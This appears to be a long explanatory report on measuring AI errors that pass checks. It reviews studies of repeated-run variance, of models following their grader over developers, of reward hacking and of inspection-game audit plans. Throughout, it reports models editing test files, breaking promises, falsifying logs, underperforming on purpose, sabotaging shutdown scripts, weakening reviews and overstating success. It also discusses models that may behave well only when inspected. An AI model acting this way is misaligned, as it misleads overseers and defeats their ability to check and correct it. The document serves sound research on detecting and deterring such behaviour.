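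OpenAI had applied those scores only when the Nerdy personality was switched on. As mentions of goblins became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality. Developers also reused some of the model's outputs as training examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, stopped using the scoring model's signal and removed examples containing creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

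## Repeating a task to see how much of the error is inconsistent

The goblins were a habit that OpenAI could trace largely to one scoring model. Many other AI errors look like accidents, because a model that gets a task wrong on one run may get it right on the next. If most AI errors were accidents, developers might treat them like typing slips and rely on ordinary sampling. The best evidence that most are accidents comes from *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Hägele, Gema and colleagues ran models on the same tasks many times and measured how much of the error changed between runs.

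### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, so it reflects consistent mistakes. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The paper's main measure is variance divided by total error, with each summed across questions before dividing. Hägele and colleagues call it "error-incoherence", though "varying share" is a plainer name.

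Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is A, and a model answers A in 21 of 30 runs and B in the other nine. If each answer is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, adds up squared differences:

- error: a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1² + 1² = 2, so the average is 0.3 × 2 = 0.60
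- bias²: (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18
- variance: 0.60 − 0.18 = 0.42

The varying share is 0.42 ÷ 0.60, or 70%. Other patterns of answers give different results.

| Answers in 30 runs (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Varying share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 A, 21 B | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 21 A, 9 B | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 21 A, 3 each of B, C and D | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

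If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, the share of its error that is inconsistent equals its accuracy on that question. A high share can therefore mean that the model is usually right rather than erratic.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested three frontier models from summer 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

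On all these tasks, the varying share was higher for questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Among runs on the same question, those longer than the median also had a clearly higher varying share than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. By contrast, raising a model's reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered the varying share for every model except Sonnet 4.

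The results for model size were mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, the inconsistent share of the error fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the rise was noisy. The team also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. In the paper's survey, one group ranked 60 animals, humans, institutions and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were also judged less coherent, but only 11 people did the ranking.

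Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Hägele and colleagues also conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. As models become more capable, both variance and the first gap should shrink. If the objective is wrong, the second gap may come to account for most of the error. They believe this second gap was negligible in their tasks, so their results provide little evidence about models trained against a check that misses some errors, where they would expect consistent errors to matter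 more.

### Criticisms of the measure

The original version of the paper called the inconsistent share of the error "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the word suggests much more than the measure supports. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 hardly ever makes a mistake, but it would count as almost entirely incoherent. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. He suggested the more precise name "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

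The measure can also make an improving model look less coherent. If a model goes from 70% wrong to 30% wrong on a question, always with the same wrong answer, its variance stays at 0.42 but the share of its error due to variance rises from 30% to 70%. The effect is stronger in the paper's main results, which use a logarithmic measure instead of the Brier score. If a model names one option per run and its most common answer is correct, the logarithmic measure attributes nearly all the error to variance. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) reports that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same raw data, with larger models varying less.

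Task difficulty may explain the link between reasoning length and inconsistency, since models tend to reason longer on harder questions. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this and try to control for it by comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question. But a long argument may be able to reach more of the answer options than a short one. The answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, even if length itself did not make a model less consistent. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

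The share of error that varies between runs also combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, or fail to look up something it needed to know. Repeating the instruction just before the decision might fix the first failure but would not fix the second. Even a model without any fault can give different answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the answers. Graham and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The sabotage mostly stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task.

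To reduce such causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that had high stakes or a clear answer. They asked 16 OpenAI and Anthropic models each question 20 times, and an AI judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions, meaning ones that no single agent could sincerely hold together. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on other researchers' examples of insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Some of the inconsistency in earlier studies may therefore come from the questions. However, Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a well-trained model should be consistent, and they did not measure whether the answers were correct.

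### Errors that vary but always pass

An estimate of how many errors remain in checked output depends more on whether the check catches an error than on whether the error appears on every run. Suppose a model writes the median function from the earlier example 30 times. The function is correct in 21 runs, but in the other nine it returns a single middle element for lists of even length. The three tests use only lists of odd length, so they accept all 30 functions.

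The true error rate is about 30%, and by the Brier calculation 70% of the error is inconsistent across repeated runs. But the tests never catch this error, so even 300 clean results would not put an upper bound on its rate.

| | The tests reject the error | The tests accept the error |
|---|---|---|
| **In every run** | The function always crashes. The developer sees this at once, but rerunning does not help. | The function always returns the middle element. The tests never show it. |
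| **In 30% of runs** | A slip sometimes breaks the code for odd-length lists. The developer can rerun until the tests pass. | The function sometimes returns the middle element. Rerunning changes which outputs are wrong, but the tests never show it. |

Zhang found a real example on one Python exercise, where 55 different wrong programs all passed the same weak tests.

Training against a check can raise the varying share while making the remaining errors harder to detect. In the earlier one-prompt example, the strongest training pressure raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 85.7% and cut the detection rate from 75% to 0.3%. If all the caught errors were one wrong answer and all the missed errors were another, the varying share rose from 67.5% to about 86%. Someone who took the varying share as a sign of random defects would trust the sampling estimate more as it became less accurate.

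The bug-fixing results of Hägele and colleagues have this limitation. For each run, they recorded which of a task's unit tests the model's code passed, and counted each failed test as error. A wrong patch that passes every test therefore counts as zero error and adds nothing to bias or variance. Rajan's attacks produced such patches for some of this benchmark's tasks. The multiple-choice results have less of this problem because the answer key states the correct option, although a key can contain mistakes.

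In a related criticism, Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model can give consistent answers and pass standard validation while its outputs gradually move away from the truth, and that a measure of consistency will not detect this. Kinne founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, and the article does not measure how often it happens in language models. Still, agreement between runs, or with a fixed check, does not establish that the answers are correct.

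### What repeated runs are good for

Repeated runs show whether rerunning a task or taking a vote is likely to help. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 30% of independent runs and is otherwise right, the majority is wrong 21.6% of the time with three runs and 7.8% with eleven. If it gives that wrong answer in 70% of runs, voting makes the result worse, and the majority of eleven is wrong 92.2% of the time. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions over groups of up to 32 runs. Doubling the group size halved the variance but left the bias unchanged, as theory predicts.

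Repeated runs reveal unreliability that a single pass rate hides. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, reports that GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeated runs in which an agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term "outcome consistency" for whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails at the same task. This consistency matters to anyone who depends on an agent, but if the check accepts some wrong answers, an agent can pass it every time and still be wrong.

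Comparing outputs can sometimes expose an error that the check misses. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, the 21 correct median functions would return 2.5, while the other nine might return 3. The disagreement would reveal a problem even without an answer key. But someone has to think to try a list of even length, and if training had led all 30 functions to use the middle-element version, they would agree on the wrong answer.

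Thirty runs can also miss a rare error. An error that occurs in 1% of runs has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the thirty. Outside a test, rerunning a task may not be possible. For example, an agent cannot take back a payment it has already sent.

Repeating a task under the same conditions also cannot show how the model would behave under different ones. RobertM objects that the paper leaves out models that deliberately behave well during measurement. A co-author replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently pursue an outcome that people do not want. The bias would appear only if the model pursued that outcome during the test. A model that expects an inspection might give 30 correct answers in a row. To find out whether that expectation affects its answers, testers have to change what the model believes about its grader.

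## Testing whether a model responds to its grader

In the median example, a developer could lead one copy of the model to believe that the grader runs only the three known tests, and lead another copy to believe that it also runs unseen tests. If only the first copy stored the answers, the error would be a strategic deviation. If both copies stored them equally often, it would probably be a selected defect.

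Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its developer's intentions and a model that follows its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Watching a model under ordinary conditions would therefore not show which of the two it follows. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI are the most thorough attempt so far to distinguish them.

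### Planting opposite beliefs

The easiest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. But the model may not believe an odd claim, and a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and act on what it thinks the testers want to see. In one transcript, a model sided with users against the grader because it expected graders to reward that choice.

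Højmark and colleagues therefore planted the beliefs through further training. For each claim about the grader, they described an invented world in which the claim is true, and had a language model expand the description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. Training on these documents teaches the model the claim as background knowledge. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI model acting on that knowledge, because the model being trained might copy the behaviour.

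A claim about the grader alone is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and switched to that style. To rule this out, the documents set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other copy learns the reverse. The result is a difference between two rates:

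gap = rate of A when the grader prefers A − rate of A when users prefer A

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers often compare odds instead. A rise from 1% to 5% is only four percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about five.

Most of the experiments used harmless choices in Python, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a one-line expression). Both options are equally correct in each case, so a model can switch between them without making its code less correct.

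### Checking that the test works

To check whether the test could identify a known preference, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One learned to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. For example, when the documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions.

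The version trained to please users did less well on three of the four sets of coding tasks, where it sided slightly with the grader against users. The researchers attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the preference for users was the weakest of the three they had instilled. Even so, this version leaned less towards the grader than the original model did.

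Two further controls help distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that is obedient in general. Some documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, without mentioning the grader. Others cited an invented European law on coding style, which should have little influence on a model writing Python.

### Results for o3 and for models trained to cheat

The researchers then tested four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. They made 36 versions of each snapshot, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between other parties changed comparatively little, though they should have grown too if the later snapshots had only become better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with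 the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Because style is a matter of taste, the researchers also ran the promise-breaking experiment mentioned earlier. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders demanded that the task be finished. Each figure below comes from about 300 runs.

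| o3 snapshot | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the early snapshot, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. In the late snapshot, they were nearly 70 times as high, even though the copy that usually broke its promise had learned that OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

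Documents that favoured finishing the task barely changed how often the late snapshot broke promises, while documents that favoured honesty made it break them much less often. The snapshot may already have been acting as though graders reward finished work.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with exploitable unit tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files.

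| Model | Average gap in the grader's favour before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These figures measure how often the models chose loops or comprehensions on short Python tasks. The planted documents never mentioned test files. If training had taught the models only to edit those files (a selected defect), their choice of loops or comprehensions should not have become more sensitive to a grader. Rewarding one kind of cheating seems to have strengthened a more general tendency. Redwood's independent impression was that this training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in the gaps. However, the absolute figures for the two are hard to compare, because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi is not an OpenAI model.

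### Limits of the test

The o3 snapshots came from a single training run and had received no safety training. The researchers also designed the promise task to force a choice between honesty and success. Most of the other tasks were short programming exercises, unlike the long projects companies now give to agents.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. If a developer finds no gap in a new model, the model may ignore its grader, or the developer may have failed to plant the belief. Documents that worked reliably took many revisions to produce, and on some tasks the models rarely recalled what they had learned.

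The extra training could also change a model in ways unrelated to the planted belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after. They searched their transcripts for signs that a model doubted the planted claims and found no clear case. They are unsure whether this will hold for more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and hide the preferences the test is meant to reveal.

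A gap also isn't evidence of errors by itself. A model that uses double quotation marks to get a higher score from its grader does no harm. The gap becomes relevant to counting errors when the grader accepts something wrong.

### What models write about their graders

Reading a model's written reasoning takes fewer resources than retraining it dozens of times. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published in March 2026, the OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3's written reasoning through part of its training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model that is supposed to be filing a factory report reasons about how somebody will grade the report.

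This reasoning became more common during training, before any safety training had begun. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also increased on hard engineering tasks. In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. The rate of successful exploits that OpenAI observed also remained very low throughout this period, so the model had not been getting through training by cheating.

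The link between this reasoning and bad behaviour is inconsistent. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then gives a safety board a copy it can falsify. The model reasoned more and more about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it began. The later training that produced the released o3 had opposite effects in two other tests.

| Test | Runs with metagaming, late snapshot | Released o3 | Runs with misaligned actions, late snapshot | Released o3 |
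|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model improved on the first test because it had learned to report honestly for good reasons or because it had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

Models rarely write this kind of reasoning in real use. OpenAI sampled recent traffic, used a monitor to flag possible cases, and reviewed those by hand. It confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These figures exclude cases that the monitor missed or that the models did not write down.

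Other evidence suggests that a considerable share of models' reasoning about graders could go unwritten. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two of the o3 snapshots wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but Højmark and colleagues found actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. They also cite two findings by Anthropic about its own models. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so the representation was affecting its behaviour.

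### How often models exploit tests

Several groups have counted how often models exploit tests, but they count different things, and the strength of their evidence that the model knew it was exploiting the test varies.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the best-known count of such cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, or roughly 30% of runs. This may be because the model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also have been harder. METR used a crude automated monitor and manual review, and thinks it may have missed many cases.

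After o3 proposed one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its exploits acceptable.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat, with 20 runs per prompt. According to the table that Rogero reproduces, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs under the original prompt, 80% when told "Please do not cheat", and 95% when asked to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended. With so few runs, the difference between 80% and 95% could be chance, but neither instruction stopped o3 from planning to cheat in most runs.

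These results show that o3 could recognise cheating, but they don't show why it cheated. An instruction changes the user's request but not the scoring program, so a model that follows its grader might ignore it, as might a model with a strong habit. On one task, o3 repeatedly tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these runs as cheating because it suspected that training had instilled the behaviour, an explanation close to the description of a selected defect.

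A year later, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. The cheating made it hard to measure the model's ability, which METR estimates by how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

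*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as searching large logs or training a small statistical model. The workspaces contained shortcuts, including files with answers computed in advance. The share of runs in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The newest of these models date from late 2025.

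Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the exploits where the model's reasoning was readable. The model typically described the shortcut as efficient or practical, for instance because reading an index would be quicker than scanning the logs. In these cases the model takes the shortcut deliberately but may not classify it as cheating.

The UK's AI Security Institute met the same difficulty in cybersecurity tests with explicit rules about what a model may attack, described in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026). Every model sometimes tried to break those rules. When asked afterwards, models called their actions wrong less than half the time, and they often had not reasoned about the rule-breaking beforehand. Some of the acts may have been misunderstandings.

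The best evidence from ordinary use is in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), for which the research organisation Transluce had AI judges examine 8,600 real coding sessions. Of the public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening a review or test without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user's projects, possibly because that user had written unusually strict review rules, so the typical rate may be lower.

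This study counted an act as "severe" if it was blatant or if its consequences were serious, so the figures are not rates of deliberate deception. Agents that skipped a review often reasoned that the change was too small to need one, which is a bad reason but has little to do with pleasing a grader.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of impossible coding tasks, found the same except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their performance on visible and held-out tests. AISI found no clear trend.

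Thaman's results suggest that the disagreement comes partly from differences in training, which seem to matter more here than ability. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but V3, which learned mostly from examples, exploited the tasks in 0.6% of runs, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

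Task difficulty also affects the comparison. When Thaman made the honest solution harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the second increase could be due to chance. A more capable model finds more tasks easy, which gives it less reason to take a shortcut, but it can also carry out exploits that a weaker model could not. The tasks in the test determine which effect is larger. A model with no exploits on easy tasks may still have some on hard ones.

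### The sceptical case

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Ape researchers often relied on striking anecdotes, attributed human traits to their animals and worked without a clear theory of what would count as language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that many of its signs copied what its teachers had just signed.

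Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in studies of AI scheming. They asked for proper control conditions, clear hypotheses and more care with words that imply intentions. By this standard, a transcript in which a model writes that it will fool the grader is anecdotal evidence. The statement may not have caused the model's behavior, and a model trained on human text can produce such statements for many reasons. In OpenAI's study, the researchers acknowledged that even with o3's full written reasoning, they could not directly tell why it had misbehaved.

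The experiment with opposite beliefs addresses much of this criticism. It compares hundreds of runs under two conditions that differ in one respect, includes pairs of parties without the grader, and does not rely on what the model writes about its motives. It came out a year after Summerfield and colleagues asked for such controls.

Their objection to the word "scheming" is harder to answer. A model can adjust its behaviour to its grader without having a hidden goal, just as a student can study only what will be on the exam without plotting against the school. OpenAI tested the late o3 snapshot on two sets of questions that had exposed broad hostility or harmful goals in other models, and found no misaligned answers.

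Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. They do not claim to have found a hidden goal. In either case, behavior that depends on what the model believes about its grader is a problem for someone estimating the errors left in checked output.

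### How selection can produce grader-following

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, explains how selection can lead to strategic errors. It treats a model as a collection of patterns of thought, each shaping the model's behaviour in some situations. A pattern gains influence during training if the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. This is compatible with Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, since thinking about the grader can be one of those computations.

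As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose a model does the task as intended in 99% of its attempts and works out what the grader will accept in the other 1%. The grader passes 90% of the first kind of attempt and 95% of the second, because it has a few faults that only the second kind exploits. After each round, the developer trains the model on the attempts that passed, so each kind's new share is proportional to its old share times its pass rate.

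| Rounds of training | Share of attempts governed by grader-following |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 13% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 150 | 97% |

A five-point difference in the pass rate is enough to change the shares, even if the model has no goals before training starts. If the grader had no faults and both patterns passed equally often, selection would favor neither and their shares would stay where they began. Which pattern ended up in control would then depend on how readily the model had formed each one.

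Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could all score well in training. A model might pursue reward, or something very close to it. It might have an unrelated long-term aim and seek high scores because they help it survive training with that aim intact, which is what researchers usually mean by scheming. Or it might have a mix of narrower drives and habits that together happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Since all three can earn the same scores, researchers cannot tell from the scores which one training has produced.

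Planting opposite beliefs about what the grader prefers can separate the patchwork from the other two, because a collection of habits should not change with those beliefs. It cannot separate the model that pursues reward from the schemer, since both will try to satisfy a grader they believe is present. Those two should differ once the grader can no longer affect anything the schemer cares about, but a test that relies on beliefs about an active grader does not cover that situation.

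## Choosing a sampling plan for each kind of error

A developer who has some idea which kind of error dominates can choose a sampling plan to match. Random defects allow the plan that takes the least work. With strategic deviations, the developer must also decide how much to inspect, because the amount of inspection can change what the model does.

### Random defects: reuse the detection rate

Suppose a check catches 75% of a model's slips and rejects 300 of 10,000 outputs, and all 300 are wrong. The model then made about 400 errors (300 / 0.75), so the check missed about 100. If the 75% comes from a trial on 100 known errors, the true detection rate could be from about 67% to 83%, and the number of missed errors from about 60 to 150.

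That is still more precise than a small direct sample. A random sample of 300 passes would contain about three errors, which is consistent with anywhere from 20 to 280 errors among all the passes.

The developer needs to measure the detection rate again whenever the model, tasks or check changes, and after further training against the check. In the one-prompt example, further training cut the rate from 75% to 23%. Rerunning failed tasks until something passes also lowers the rate.

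A small sample can show whether the rate is out of date. Here the developer expects about three errors in 300 passes. If the old rate still held, a held-out check would find ten or more errors in fewer than one in 500 such samples, so finding ten means the rate has probably changed.

### Selected defects: sample the outputs that passed

If training or selection has used the check, the developer should draw accepted outputs at random and give them to a held-out check. The estimate then has two parts:

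total errors = rejected errors + accepted outputs × wrong share of accepted outputs

Suppose the deployed check rejects 411 of 10,000 outputs, all wrong, and accepts 9,589. The developer samples 300 of the accepted outputs, and the held-out check finds 43 errors, or 14.3%. If the same share of all 9,589 accepted outputs is wrong, the deployed check missed about 1,374 errors. Adding the 411 it caught gives a total of about 1,785 errors, or 17.9% of all outputs.

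These figures match the one-prompt example after training, where the true error rate was 17.8% and the estimate based on the old detection rate was 5.5%. The 95% interval is roughly 4 points either way. For a user who receives only accepted outputs, the relevant figure is 14.3%, since the rejected errors never reach them.

| Errors found in the sample | Wrong share of accepted outputs | All errors in the 10,000 |
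|---|---|---|
| 43 in 300 | 10% to 18% | 14% to 22% |
| 0 in 300 | At most 1.0% | At most 5.1% |
| 0 in 3,000 | At most 0.1% | At most 4.2% |

Up to about 96 errors could remain among the accepted outputs in the second-to-last row, and up to about 10 in the last row. The total error rate can't fall below 4.1%, because the developer already knows of 411 errors.

The table assumes that the held-out check is always right. If it catches only 80% of the errors that the first check misses, the 43 errors it found represent about 54, and the total rises to 21.3%. If it rejects correct outputs, some of the 43 are not errors, and the total falls. Zhang could confirm only about half of the disagreements on the Python exercises as real errors, so someone should read the 43 before reporting a rate. The deployed check may reject correct outputs too. If it does, the developer should also sample the 411.

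An error rate estimated from grouped outputs needs a wider interval when errors within a group are correlated. Suppose the 300 outputs are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to be right or wrong together. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between two outputs on the same task. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the interval widens from about 4 points either way to about 9. The 300 outputs then give about as much information as 55 independent ones, so if no errors are found, the upper bound on the error rate is about 5.5% instead of 1%.

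Drawing outputs one at a time from the full list avoids this problem, but predicting errors on new tasks still requires a sample that covers many tasks.

Studying the training record more closely cannot replace the held-out check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares a case where every output the check accepts is correct with one where the same check accepts some wrong outputs. Training uses only the check's verdicts, so the outputs, scores and model parameters follow the same distribution in both cases. A monitor that reads only this record therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

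### Strategic deviations: the inspection game

Game theorists began studying inspection in the 1960s to work out how to verify arms-control treaties. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys the models that followed, which treat inspection as a statistical test of someone who may be trying to pass it.

In the simplest version, a model gains g from a deviation that nobody catches and loses L if someone does. The developer inspects a share q of outputs, and each inspection catches a deviation with probability d. The chance of being caught is qd, so the expected payoff from deviating is

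(1 − qd) × g − qd × L

Behaving as intended earns zero. Deviation stops paying when this expression is zero or less, which means

q ≥ g / (d × (g + L))

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same threshold for a citizen who may break the law and an inspector who sometimes fails to notice. If g is 1 and L is 9, the developer must inspect 12.5% of outputs when d is 0.8. When d is 0.05, the formula gives 200%, so even inspecting every output is not enough.

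| Detection rate (d) | Share to inspect if L = 9 | Share to inspect if L = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.05 | Not possible | 20% |
| 0 | Not possible | Not possible |

A larger loss can make up for weak detection, but not for a complete blind spot. The value of d should also be the detection rate for the deviation the model would choose. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the violator picks the method that inspectors are least likely to detect. A check that catches 80% of ordinary errors may catch far fewer deviations chosen this way.

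The developer also has to keep inspecting when inspections find nothing. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) analyses inspectors who bear a cost for each inspection and earn a reward for each catch. At equilibrium, the violation rate equals the cost divided by the reward, whatever the penalty for violators. A heavier penalty only lets inspectors inspect less often. Outside equilibrium, inspections and violations rise and fall in a cycle. When violations become rare, the expected reward no longer covers the cost of inspecting, so inspectors cut back and violations return. In simulations with finite populations, heavy penalties did suppress crime, because chance fluctuations could eliminate it.

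An AI team that cuts its audits after a few clean months could start the same cycle. In the theory, the inspector prevents this by committing to a random schedule in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the other party can count. In that model, the commitment keeps the other party acting legally for as long as visits remain. If an AI team selects each output for inspection independently, with no fixed quota, a model cannot infer that the inspections have run out.

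### The same threshold in training

The inequality does not require anyone to calculate. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a large population whose members sometimes copy others who did better. If v is the share of violators, it changes in proportion to

v × (1 − v) × (g − d × q × (g + L))

Violators become rarer exactly when q is above the threshold, even if nobody in the population knows what q is.

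Reinforcement learning can work the same way if sampled inspections feed the reward. Suppose the reward is a for a passing output, b for an honest failure, and c for a wrong output that an inspection catches. A wrong output that passes the deployed check then earns a − qd × (a − c) on average. On a task that the model can't yet solve, the alternative is an honest failure, so training favours the wrong output unless that average is b or less. With g = a − b and L = b − c, this condition is the same inequality. A correct output always earns a, so on tasks that the model can solve, any effective inspection makes training favour correct answers.

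Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran experiments in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that can be used to test this threshold. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on LeetCode programming problems with a flawed grader that would run a test function supplied by the model. At the start, about a quarter of the model's outputs passed only by using this exploit. A pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught exploit −2.5, so g and L were both 3. The full test suite caught every exploit, by their definition, so d was 1 and the threshold was 50%.

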